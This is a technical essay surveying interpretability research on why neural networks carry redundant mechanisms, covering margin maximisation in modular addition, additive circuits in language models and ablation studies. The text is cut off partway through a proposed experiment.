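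### The widest margin uses every frequency

A network can get a wide margin with a few frequencies, but it needs all of them to get the widest possible margin. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer, no bias terms and neurons that square their input. The proof requires at least $4(p-1)$ hidden neurons and a prime $p$ above 2.

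They measure the size of the weights with an unusual norm. It takes the length of each neuron's weight vector, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. With this norm fixed at 1, the largest possible value of the smallest margin in the dataset is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{p^{1/2}(p-1)}.$$

In any network that reaches this value, every active neuron has a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ belongs to at least one neuron.

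A short argument shows why using all the frequencies helps. Each cosine wave sums to zero over the $p$ candidate answers. If the amplitudes add up to $T$, the right answer scores $T$, so the wrong answers must average $-T/(p-1)$. The strongest wrong answer can't score below that average, so the margin is at most

$$T + \frac{T}{p-1} = \frac{Tp}{p-1}.$$

A network reaches this limit only if all the wrong answers tie, which requires every frequency to have the same amplitude. With thirteen numbers and a total amplitude of 10, using all six frequencies equally gives a margin of 10.8 and a probability of 0.9998 for the right answer.

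In these networks, a neuron's contribution to the logits grows with the cube of the length of its weight vector, so splitting a contribution among several neurons leaves the norm used in the proof unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights instead, so splitting increases the penalty, as the theorem of Varma and colleagues describes. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary weight decay favours using every frequency.

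Morwani and colleagues also trained networks to check the theory. When they used their norm as the penalty, the networks came close to the predicted margin and used all the frequencies. In a network with ordinary ReLU neurons and weight decay, most neurons were each close to a single frequency, but less exactly.

The gains from extra frequencies shrink quickly. At modulus 113 and a fixed total amplitude, one frequency gives about 0.15% of the maximum margin that all 56 could give, while the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found give almost half. This makes it less surprising that transformers use only a handful.

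Architecture also affects how many frequencies a network learns. McCracken and colleagues found that feed-forward networks with one hidden layer learned every frequency when each input number had its own input unit. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding cut the number to a handful, and they say they don't know why.

### Majority voting within a frequency

A single neuron doesn't produce the clean cosine wave we have assumed for each frequency so far. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how many noisy neurons combine into a nearly clean signal. They trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and all eleven frequencies appeared.

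Each neuron also has a phase $\phi$, which says how far its wave is shifted around the circle. For inputs $x$ and $y$, He and colleagues show that a neuron that squares its input adds to the logit of candidate $j$ an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\left(\frac{w(x-y)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(wj+2\phi) + \cos(w(x+y+j)+4\phi)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the signal, which peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise, and the larger has twice the signal's amplitude. A single neuron can therefore easily give a wrong answer a higher score than the right one.

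Only the noise terms depend on the phase. If a frequency has several neurons whose phases spread evenly around the circle, their noise terms point in different directions and cancel, while their signals add up. In this formula, three equally strong neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel the noise exactly. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly, which He and colleagues call phase symmetry. They describe the result as majority voting, in which each neuron casts a biased vote and the biases cancel.

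The formula is for neurons that square their input, but the network had ReLU neurons. He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring after training, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With functions such as $x$ and $x^3$, which have no even component, accuracy dropped to about 4%, which is chance level.

The factor $\cos^2(w(x-y)/2)$ remains after the noise has cancelled, and it depends on the inputs, so a frequency can be strong on some pairs and weak on others. With thirteen numbers, frequency 1 keeps only 1.5% of its strength when the two inputs are six apart, while frequency 5 keeps 32%. A second frequency therefore helps separate the right answer from its neighbours and also supplies most of the signal on inputs where the first has almost none.

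Even with every frequency present and all the phases balanced, this factor leaves two false peaks. He and colleagues prove that the logit of candidate $j$ is then

$$\frac{aN}{2}\left[-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(j = x+y) + \frac{p}{4}\,\mathbb{1}(j = 2x) + \frac{p}{4}\,\mathbb{1}(j = 2y)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons per frequency, $a$ is their common strength, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the modulus is 13, the right answer is 8, and the false peaks are at 6 and 10.

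When the two inputs differ, the right answer leads the false peaks by $aNp/8$ and all other wrong answers by twice that. The false peaks therefore halve the margin. They arise because this network applies the same weights to both inputs. The networks of Morwani and colleagues have separate weights for each input, so all the wrong answers can tie.

He and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of neurons and found the widest margin between the right answer and the wrong ones when all the frequencies were present and the phases were even. They attribute the variety to competition between frequencies within each neuron when training starts from small random weights. The frequency that comes to dominate depends on its initial strength and alignment. These differ between neurons, so several frequencies would appear early in training even if they did nothing for the margin.

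### When one frequency cannot pick the answer

Any one frequency is enough in the ideal formula if the modulus is prime. With a composite modulus, a frequency that shares a factor with the modulus gives several answers exactly the same score, so it only narrows the choice.

A frequency that leaves several possible answers can still help if other frequencies narrow the answer differently. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is $7 \times 13$. A remainder of 3 after division by 7 leaves thirteen possible answers, and a remainder of 10 after division by 13 leaves seven. Only the number 10 fits both. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, every such pair of remainders fits exactly one answer. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of this idea for both prime and composite moduli, in which each frequency favours a set of answers and the sum picks out the one they share.

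*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example where one frequency is indispensable. A transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113 did so by applying the addition algorithm to exponents. This works because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 112. The network used frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 on these exponents.

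The four frequencies are not interchangeable, because 112 is composite. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 each give the right exponent the same score as the exponent 56 places away, which belongs to the negative of the right answer. Only frequency 47 separates the two, so without it every right answer would tie with its negative in the ideal formula. Frequency 47 is enough to identify the right answer by itself, and in the ideal formula the other three only widen the margin.

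Nguyen found the same mechanism at ten prime moduli from 59 to 113, with four to seven frequencies each.

### Does one frequency suffice in a real network?

Even with a prime modulus, one frequency is enough only if the network's errors are smaller than the margin that frequency leaves. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) calculated that, with cosine weights and random phases, a single ReLU neuron's average contribution to the right answer's logit is only 0.28 times its standard deviation. If the neurons are independent, summing their contributions multiplies this ratio by the square root of the number of neurons, so 256 neurons bring it to about 4.5.

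Swaroop then built networks of such neurons for addition modulo 97, without any training.

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4% |
| 64 | 37% |
| 128 | 75% |
| 256 | 98% |
| 512 | 99.99% |

The neurons were assigned the available frequencies in turn, so each neuron in the 16-neuron network had a different frequency. If the wave at each frequency had been clean, the network would always have been right, but one neuron per frequency was too few to cancel the noise. A network therefore needs many neurons for even one usable frequency, and these neurons are not spare copies of one another.

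Trained networks handle the noise better than networks with random phases would. The even phases that He and colleagues found cancel more of it. Swaroop also found that trained ReLU neurons had input weights close to square waves, which improve the ratio slightly, to 0.30.

The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much error remains. Their five-frequency formula left 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained, so the typical error was about 22% of the logits' spread. For five frequencies of amplitude 1, an error of that relative size is about 0.35, or a seventh of the margin of 2.41. For one frequency of amplitude 1, it is about 0.16, or a hundred times the margin of 0.0015. A network with a single frequency and the same relative error would often be wrong.

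This estimate probably exaggerates the problem. The unexplained part of the logits is not random noise, and training would do more to make a frequency accurate if the network depended on it alone. The single-frequency networks of McCracken and colleagues have an average margin of 2.82, so training can sometimes make one frequency accurate enough.

There is also evidence that the waves themselves do the selecting, with no help from the unexplained remainder. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, fitted waves to the logits of two networks trained on addition modulo 31, and the fitted function alone classified every unseen pair correctly. (The learning rule changed how many neurons carried the computation, but the algorithm stayed the same.)

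Some groups of neurons look redundant when judged by accuracy alone. In one network for modulus 91, McCracken and colleagues found two groups of four neurons whose weights mixed several frequencies. Deleting either group hardly changed accuracy.

How many frequencies are spare depends on the modulus and the size of the network's errors. At modulus 13, one frequency gives a margin of 11% of its amplitude, which an imprecise network could plausibly preserve. At modulus 113, the margin is only 0.15%, so the network may need a second or third frequency to get the answers right. Once the margin is well above the network's errors, further frequencies mainly widen it.

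## Do language models also stack mechanisms behind one answer?

Language models add up several contributions to reach one answer, but in the best-studied cases the mechanisms mostly supply different evidence, and the model needs more than one of them to answer correctly. Models also often have more than one way to produce the same word. It is harder to tell than in modular addition whether these redundant mechanisms mainly widen the margin, because nobody has worked out the full algorithm that language models use.

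### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, in *Summing Up the Facts*, gave the first clear account of this additive pattern in a language model. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The right answer has to fit both the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (being in a country). Four mechanisms add to the score of "Italy":

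- Subject heads are attention heads that read from the subject. They support facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", whatever the question is.
- Relation heads read from the words "country of" and support many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads read from both places and do both jobs.
- Feed-forward layers support many countries without favouring the right one.

Subject heads can misfire. On a prompt that asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still supports "basketball".

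Some made-up scores show how the mechanisms combine.

| Support from | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The subject heads alone leave Italy tied with Rome, and the relation heads alone leave it tied with Spain. Together they give Italy a margin of 2.

Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif and define it by three conditions. Several components must each support the right answer, their effects on the other answers must differ, and their sum must favour the right answer even if some of them alone would produce a wrong one. They chose the second condition to exclude identical components that only make the model more confident.

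Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores +0.5, while 8 and 9 score −0.5, so neither test is enough alone.

They found that most of the mechanisms could not do the task alone, but their sum was much more reliable. The evidence comes mainly from direct logit attribution, which measures what each component writes to the output in a normal run. They also replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, and average performance did not fall, which supports the claim that these heads ignore the subject. The prompts were a small handwritten set, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, though the correct answer usually ranked first.

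So factual recall mostly resembles the case in which two mechanisms are enough together but not alone. Whether one mechanism is enough can vary by prompt. For example, one subject head in Pythia supports "basketball" but no other sport. If that head alone put "basketball" first for Kobe Bryant, the relation heads would only widen that answer's lead.

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to use this arrangement because several shallow circuits take fewer steps than one deep circuit. Each circuit can also support some wrong answers with little effect on the output, as long as the right answer ends up far enough ahead for softmax to give it nearly all the probability.

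### Counting the components behind a word

Oskin asked how many components contribute to a model's next word in ordinary text. The baseline, a twelve-layer model that Oskin trained, has 46,080 components, counting each feed-forward unit and each attention channel as one. A component's contribution is again its term in the signed sum for the token's logit, and the net is the total of these terms.

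The number of components that carry 90% of a prediction depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose two components contribute +5 and +3, a hundred contribute +0.5 each, and another hundred contribute −0.5 each. The net is 8, and the two largest components supply all of it. Reaching 90% of the positive contributions takes 91 components, and reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored takes 181.

On the baseline, the three counts had medians of 53, 11,974 and 23,971 over 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 30%. The contributions against the predicted token added up to twenty times the net, compared with a median of seven times across all eighteen models. So thousands of components besides those 53 also support the token, but thousands more cancel them out.

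Most of the cancelling contributions don't seem to support a rival word. Oskin searched for components that specifically suppress the runner-up and found no more suppression of it than of any other token. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of its input. Oskin interprets this part as maintenance, which moves information between layers and has large effects on individual logits that mostly cancel.

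Oskin then ran two experiments on the same model. The first removed components in order of contribution, largest first, until the prediction changed. This took a median of 13 removals, while removing the same number at random rarely changed the prediction. Some predictions stayed the same no matter how many components on the list were removed.

The second experiment looked for a small set that could produce the token with every other component at that position set to zero. The search started from the components found in the first experiment. If the token did not appear, the search added components that feed the ones already in the set. Once the token appeared, the search dropped every member it could do without. The median set had eight components. Eight random components never produced the token in any of the 115 predictions for which the search succeeded, and the eight largest contributors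 did so in only 7%. (Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model got with every component at the position set to zero.)

In the same measurements on twelve models trained by other people, the median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16 components, depending on the model. The table shows the baseline and six of the twelve models.

| Model | Components carrying 90% of the net | Top components whose removal changes the token | Smallest sufficient set found |
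|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 81 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT (125 million) | 31 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 (1 billion) | 208 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 162 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 191 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 330 | 34 | 2 |

In Gemma-3, a single component was enough for 49 of the 134 predictions on which the search succeeded. A smaller sample of such predictions was mostly punctuation and function words.

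The search can miss smaller sets, so every set size is an upper bound. It also failed on 28 of the 60 predictions tried with the largest Qwen model. If those were the harder predictions, the median set size of two describes only the easier ones.

### What the gap between 53 and 8 can show

Margin-building would produce a gap like this. If eight components can put a token first and 53 contribute substantially to its score, the others could be extending its lead. But the gap has other possible explanations.

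One is that most of the support isn't specific to the winning token. In six models, the runner-up's net contribution was between 63% and 84% of the winner's. If the components give the winner a net score of 10, they also give the runner-up about 6.3 to 8.4, so the lead is only 1.6 to 3.7. A component that supports both tokens equally counts towards the 53 but adds nothing to the lead. (Oskin's margin is the lead of the model's chosen token over the runner-up, whether or not the choice is correct.)

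Setting everything else to zero also removes the runner-up's support, so eight components can win against almost no competition when they might not win in the intact model. The first experiment suggests that this competition matters, because the runner-up overtakes the original token once the 13 largest contributors are gone, even though thousands of components that support the original token remain.

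Oskin partly addressed the worry about zeros by filling the position with the fixed linear function of each layer's input instead. Under a simpler search, this gave a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the rest were zero. The small sets therefore don't depend on using zeros, but the linear function may not restore the support that rivals had.

Some of the eight components matter because they feed others in the set, even though the direct count assigns them little or no importance. The eight are therefore not simply the most important of the 53, and subtracting 8 from 53 doesn't give the number of spare components.

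A better test would be to remove the supposedly spare components from an otherwise normal run. If the token stayed first but its lead shrank, those components were building margin. Oskin did nearly the reverse, keeping only the components that carried 90% of the token's net score, a median of 57 in this test. This reduced the lead by 10.8 logits, while keeping the same number of random components reduced it by 36.2. So a set of components that accounts for 90% of a token's score can fall far short of preserving its lead. The reduction also includes any effect the removed components had through the ones that remained, so it doesn't measure margin-building alone.

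Oskin also found that confident predictions need fewer components to reach 90% of the net. This goes against the simplest version of margin-building, in which a model becomes more confident by using more components, but it doesn't rule out a few strong components building the margin.

The best evidence of redundancy in these experiments comes from repeating the search from a random starting set. The repeat succeeded for 85% of predictions, against 89% for the original search, and found sets of the same median size. On average, the two sets found for a prediction shared 31% of their combined members (a Jaccard overlap of 0.31). For a fifth of predictions they shared none, so the model sometimes has two separate sets of components that can each produce the same word. It is still unknown how much each set contributes to the word's lead when both are active.

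A wide margin can itself make separate circuits easier to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves this for a linear approximation of a transformer. Two circuits give the same answers if their contributions to every logit differ by less than half the margin, because changing each of two logits by less than that amount cannot close the gap between them. With a margin of 4, the contributions can differ by almost 2 on every logit. The theorem assumes that two such circuits exist, so it does not show how common they are. Still, circuits that pass the same accuracy test may support the answer by quite different amounts.

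### Parallel pathways in arithmetic and other tasks

Larger models also use parallel pathways for arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses something like a memorised addition table for single digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the final digit together are enough to give 95.

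These pathways complement each other, because the estimate cannot supply the last digit and the last digit alone leaves ten possible answers below 100. An intervention in a different setting confirms this division of labour. The same addition-table feature helps the model predict the year in a journal citation, where the volume number and the journal's founding date imply 1995. Replacing that feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998, as expected for a sum that ends in 8. If another pathway had also been supplying the 5, the prediction might have stayed at 1995.

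This is similar to how modular addition combines frequencies that are each weak at ruling out different wrong answers. The main difference is that with a prime modulus, one clean frequency can select the answer on its own, while neither of Claude's two pathways can.

Circuits found for arithmetic in different formats may be largely one mechanism. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic written in symbols, in computer code and in word problems. The overlap between the three sets peaks at a limited size instead of growing steadily as the sets get larger, which suggests a compact shared core.

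Mechanisms are more redundant in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Makou and colleagues cite evidence that several pathways write the answer token at the same time, one drawing on the written reasoning, another on the question and another on worked examples in the prompt. They describe these pathways as functionally interchangeable.

If the written reasoning already states the answer, copying it would be enough, and the other pathways would mainly increase the answer's lead over the alternatives. Of these cases, this is the closest to redundancy that widens the margin. The pathways' agreement could also overstate the evidence. The model derived its reasoning from the question, so a misreading of the question could affect both the reasoning and the pathways that use the question directly.

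Language models can also reach the same fact through different layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 2,000 facts each. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a small sequence of layers that could process the name and lead to "German". The layers in between received activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so they could not supply the answer.

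The first path the search found was usually short and early. In Llama, it had about six steps and ended around layer 5 of 32. When the search continued into later layers, it found a different path for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. Llama's second paths averaged nine or ten steps and ended around layer 14. In about a third of prompts, the start of one path could also be joined to the end of the other.

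The two paths recover the same fact about the same person, so they are more redundant than Claude's two addition pathways. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the second path in a normal run, and say it may be a leftover from training. If it is active only during the experiment, like attention heads that take over when others are ablated, it adds nothing to the usual margin. The second path's depth also depends on the method. In Llama, it ended around layer 18 when the skipped layers received a copy of the name's earlier activations instead of the other person's.

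### Removing several features from Geneformer

Joint ablation is a more direct way to look for overlap. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied it to Geneformer, a transformer that takes genes as input instead of words and was trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to break a layer's activity into simpler features and selected features associated with the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov then removed these features singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on features in the last layer.

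For three features, the redundancy ratio is

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|},$$

where each $d$ is the standardised change caused by removing the features in its subscript. A ratio of 1 means that the effects add exactly. An earlier study of 20 pairs had found a median of 0.74. For triples from the same process, the average was 0.59. If each feature had an effect of 1 alone, removing two would have an effect of about 1.5 and removing three about 1.8.

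The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94% of about 5,000 measurements and larger in only seven. Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry largely redundant information.

The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion. The table shows what removing two components would do in three simple arrangements. In the first two, each component adds 3 to the margin, like the exact copies described earlier.

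| Arrangement and measure | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, change in margin | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Two copies, change in probability | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.498 | 5.5 |
| A chain in which B depends on A, change in output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Copies that build margin give a ratio of 1 or more, because each compensates for the loss of the other until both are removed. We would expect a ratio below 1 from a chain, where removing either link already stops the signal. The features in each Geneformer triple came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so earlier ones could easily have fed later ones. A perfect chain of three would give a ratio of 0.33, and three independent contributions would give 1. The observed 0.59 could reflect a mixture of chained and independent contributions.

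Kendiukhov tested only eight triples and measured their effects on internal features, not on the model's output scores. The results show that the features' effects overlap, but they provide little evidence that spare mechanisms widen Geneformer's margins. A more direct test would remove features from the same layer, which cannot feed into one another within a single pass, and measure the change in the output margin.

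## Is widening the margin really the main reason for redundancy?

Wider margins are a good explanation for why small networks use several frequencies for modular addition, but there is much less evidence that they are the main reason for redundancy in general. Four other explanations fit some of the same findings and make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Wider margins | Removing a spare mechanism shrinks the margin but changes few answers. Training that stops rewarding wide margins produces fewer mechanisms. |
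| Averaging out errors | Spare components do the same computation with independent errors, and more of them means fewer mistakes on new inputs. |
| Covering different inputs | Removing a mechanism causes mistakes on the inputs it handles and few elsewhere. |
| Tolerance to damage | Redundancy grows when training itself includes damage. |
| Leftovers of training | Redundancy depends on the network's size, initial weights and learning rule, even when the margin stays the same. |

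Adding the logits of two mechanisms can widen the margin, average out errors and protect against damage at the same time, so showing that redundancy has one of these benefits doesn't show that it arose for that reason.

### Averaging out errors

If $n$ components each compute the right answer plus some error, and the errors are independent, averaging their outputs divides the typical error by $\sqrt{n}$.

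Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and tested the network without retraining it. Above a critical size, a subset made about as many mistakes as a whole network of the same width. Quadrupling the subset's size roughly halved the gap between its error rate and that of an ensemble of 20 networks.

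One network, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, had 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. It took about 100 of them to form a clone, a subset that could classify almost every training image without the rest of the layer. The layer therefore had room for about five clones, and on most training images four of them were spare and could only affect the margin. On new images, the extra clones also corrected mistakes, which scaling up the logits cannot do.

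The timing also fits the margin explanation. In one network, the clones could fit the training images by themselves only after the full network had done so. By then, the loss could fall only through wider margins. Clones also appeared only with weight decay, which can penalize a contribution less when several weights share it. These experiments therefore don't separate averaging from widening the margin as explanations for redundancy.

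Language models may average across layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, analysed about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models and found that the part of the loss that depended on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern if each layer approximated the same overall change with an independent error. The error in their average would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error.

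Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks that learned to match the output probabilities of a 128-layer network with random weights. A network that already matches those probabilities gains nothing from a wider margin, so the reward for widening the margin can't be the only reason for this kind of redundancy. However, they inferred averaging from how the loss and the layers' updates changed with depth, and they say they can't rule out other mechanisms.

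Ordinary text also limits how far a wider margin can lower the loss. If a sentence continues with a particular word 60% of the time, average cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 60%, and a wider margin would raise it. In modular addition, widening the margin keeps lowering the loss, but this is true of language only where the next word is practically certain or the model has memorised its training text.

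In modular addition, we can directly compare averaging over more neurons at the same frequency with adding new frequencies. He et al. built networks with 128 neurons for modulus 23 and divided the neurons among different numbers of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about $7\times10^{-15}$ with all eleven. Each extra frequency left fewer neurons for the others, so moving neurons to a new frequency lowered the loss more than keeping them on an existing one.

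Averaging still mattered within each frequency. When He and colleagues restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle, so that the noise could not cancel, the loss rose to 4.82, higher than the loss from a uniform guess. In these networks, neurons with the same frequency mainly average out errors, while separate frequencies mainly widen the margin. Because they set the weights by hand, the comparison shows what each arrangement can achieve, but not why training would produce it.

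### Different rules for different inputs

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that each apply to some inputs. When Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another might respond because the first number is even. About 200 neurons in each of the model's last 16 layers were enough for most of its arithmetic performance, and an automated test matched 91% of them to a recognisable rule.

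They then removed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on average on prompts where the rule applied, and it usually fell less on other prompts. We would expect this difference if the rules cover different inputs.

But the model still answered about two thirds of the affected prompts correctly. Some of the removed neurons were probably inactive on those prompts, since they don't always respond when their rule applies. On other prompts, the remaining rules were enough. The same rule can therefore be essential for one sum and only widen the margin on another. Coverage could explain why the model learned the rule, even if on most inputs it only widens the margin.

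Having more rules didn't make the model more reliable. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to the wrong ones, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. (The comparison leaves out their support for wrong answers, so it doesn't give the margin.)

A later paper, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), suggests that the rules may be fragments of circuits that work digit by digit, rather than separate mechanisms. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 could be tracking the last digit, and a neuron for results between 200 and 290 could be tracking a higher one. If so, the model would need both to get the answer, much as Claude needs both of its addition pathways. The evidence so far is a small exploratory analysis.

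The rules also don't seem to exist mainly to cover different formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, the core shared across formats was clearest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format, so covering formats is a more plausible explanation for them than for the core.

### Tolerance to damage

Dropout randomly switches off neurons at each training step, so a network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured dropout's effect in small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They separated redundant information, which several neurons each provide, from synergistic information, which is available only from several neurons together.

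Proca and colleagues tested networks on two tasks, copying the first of two inputs and reporting whether the two inputs differed. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. The copying networks could then lose more than half their neurons before performance suffered. The comparison task requires combining the inputs, and networks still failed quickly on it when the researchers removed the most synergistic neurons.

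These results show that damage during training can cause redundancy, but networks become redundant without it too. Sager and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 31 without dropout. After losing its two strongest input frequencies, it still got 83% of unseen pairs right.

### How the learning rule changes the number of neurons

The same work, *Grokking Can Be Steered*, gives the best evidence that much redundancy is a by-product of training. Sager and colleagues measured how evenly a layer's neurons contribute with

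$$\text{participation} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights and $n$ is the number of neurons. If half the neurons have equal weights and the other half have none, participation is 0.5.

With ordinary training, participation in the first hidden layer was about 0.60, as if 154 of the 256 neurons contributed equally and the rest not at all. About 84 neurons were almost unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights at every step, making the gradients the same size across neurons without changing their directions. Participation rose to 0.99, equivalent to 254 neurons.

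The average margin barely changed, from 5.02 to 5.15, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks used the same wave-based algorithm, although the waves explained only 57% of the variance in the first network's logits and 42% in the second's.

The cause was the balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. A neuron with a small gradient can't offset the decay, so its weights shrink until it hardly contributes. Adjusting only each neuron's decay also raised participation to 0.99. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient and the decay together, keeping the ratio between them the same, participation stayed at 0.57.

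Switching a trained network to equal learning signals also spread out a circuit that had already formed. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs (passes through the training data), while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

Spreading the computation had both benefits and costs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Equal learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy as random deletion rises from 0 to 80% of neurons | 67% | 77% |
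| Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50%, most damaging first | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable with accuracy at 90% or more, smallest first | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction afterwards (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication afterwards (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The spread-out network tolerated damage better, although neither network was damaged during training. Its tolerance was a side effect of how evenly the weights were distributed. Directly setting the outgoing weights to be even, without changing the gradients, gave the same tolerance to random deletion.

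The ordinary network was easier to prune than the spread-out one and learned subtraction faster, in 652 epochs rather than 1,480. When Sager and colleagues removed its almost unused neurons before teaching it subtraction, it took 1,204 epochs, so those neurons accounted for about two thirds of its advantage in speed.

Dropout also spreads the circuit, but it raises both the margin and the weight norm. To compare the margins fairly, we can estimate each network's margin at the same weight norm. With three layers of weights, the margin grows roughly with the cube of the norm.

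| Training | Participation | Margin | Weight norm | Estimated margin at a norm of 26.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 5.0 | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Equal learning signals | 0.99 | 5.2 | 26.7 | 4.8 |
| Dropout of 10% | 0.95 | 5.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |
| Dropout of 50% | 0.99 | 6.8 | 30.2 | 4.4 |
| Deep feedback control | 0.92 | 0.54 | 13.1 | 4.3 |

None of the methods that spread the circuit improved the margin for a given weight norm. Dropout widened the margin, but by no more than its larger weights would produce. Deep feedback control is a learning rule in which a controller pushes the output towards a target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. Its margin was much smaller, mostly because its weights were smaller.

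We therefore can't infer what neurons do from how many there are. One network had 254 contributing neurons and another had 154, but their margins differed by less than 3%, so the higher count is not evidence that the extra hundred build margin. The counts can differ much more than this. In layers with 2,048 neurons, ordinary training used the equivalent of 332, while training with equal learning signals used the equivalent of 2,046.

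Spreading a computation over more neurons also differs from adding frequencies. If ten neurons carry a wave cleanly, sharing the same total amplitude among a hundred leaves the logits unchanged, whereas adding a frequency can widen the margin at the same total amplitude.

In practice, redundancy and margin can change together, but they did not in an experiment by Sager and colleagues. When only the six strongest frequencies were kept, the ordinary network got 86% of unseen pairs right and the spread-out network got 69%. The spread-out network depended on more frequencies, but its margin was almost the same as the ordinary network's.

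The ordinary network also needed most of these frequencies. With only the two strongest, it was right on 23% of unseen pairs, although an ideal network could do the task with one.

Frequencies can also be left over from training, because each neuron's frequency depends largely on its initial weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that a network with 1,024 neurons, trained on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, learned every frequency and used each about equally often.

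Chance can't easily explain the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues found, whereas the margin explanation predicts it.

### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to stop rewarding wide margins and count the mechanisms that remain. One suitable loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; M-m),$$

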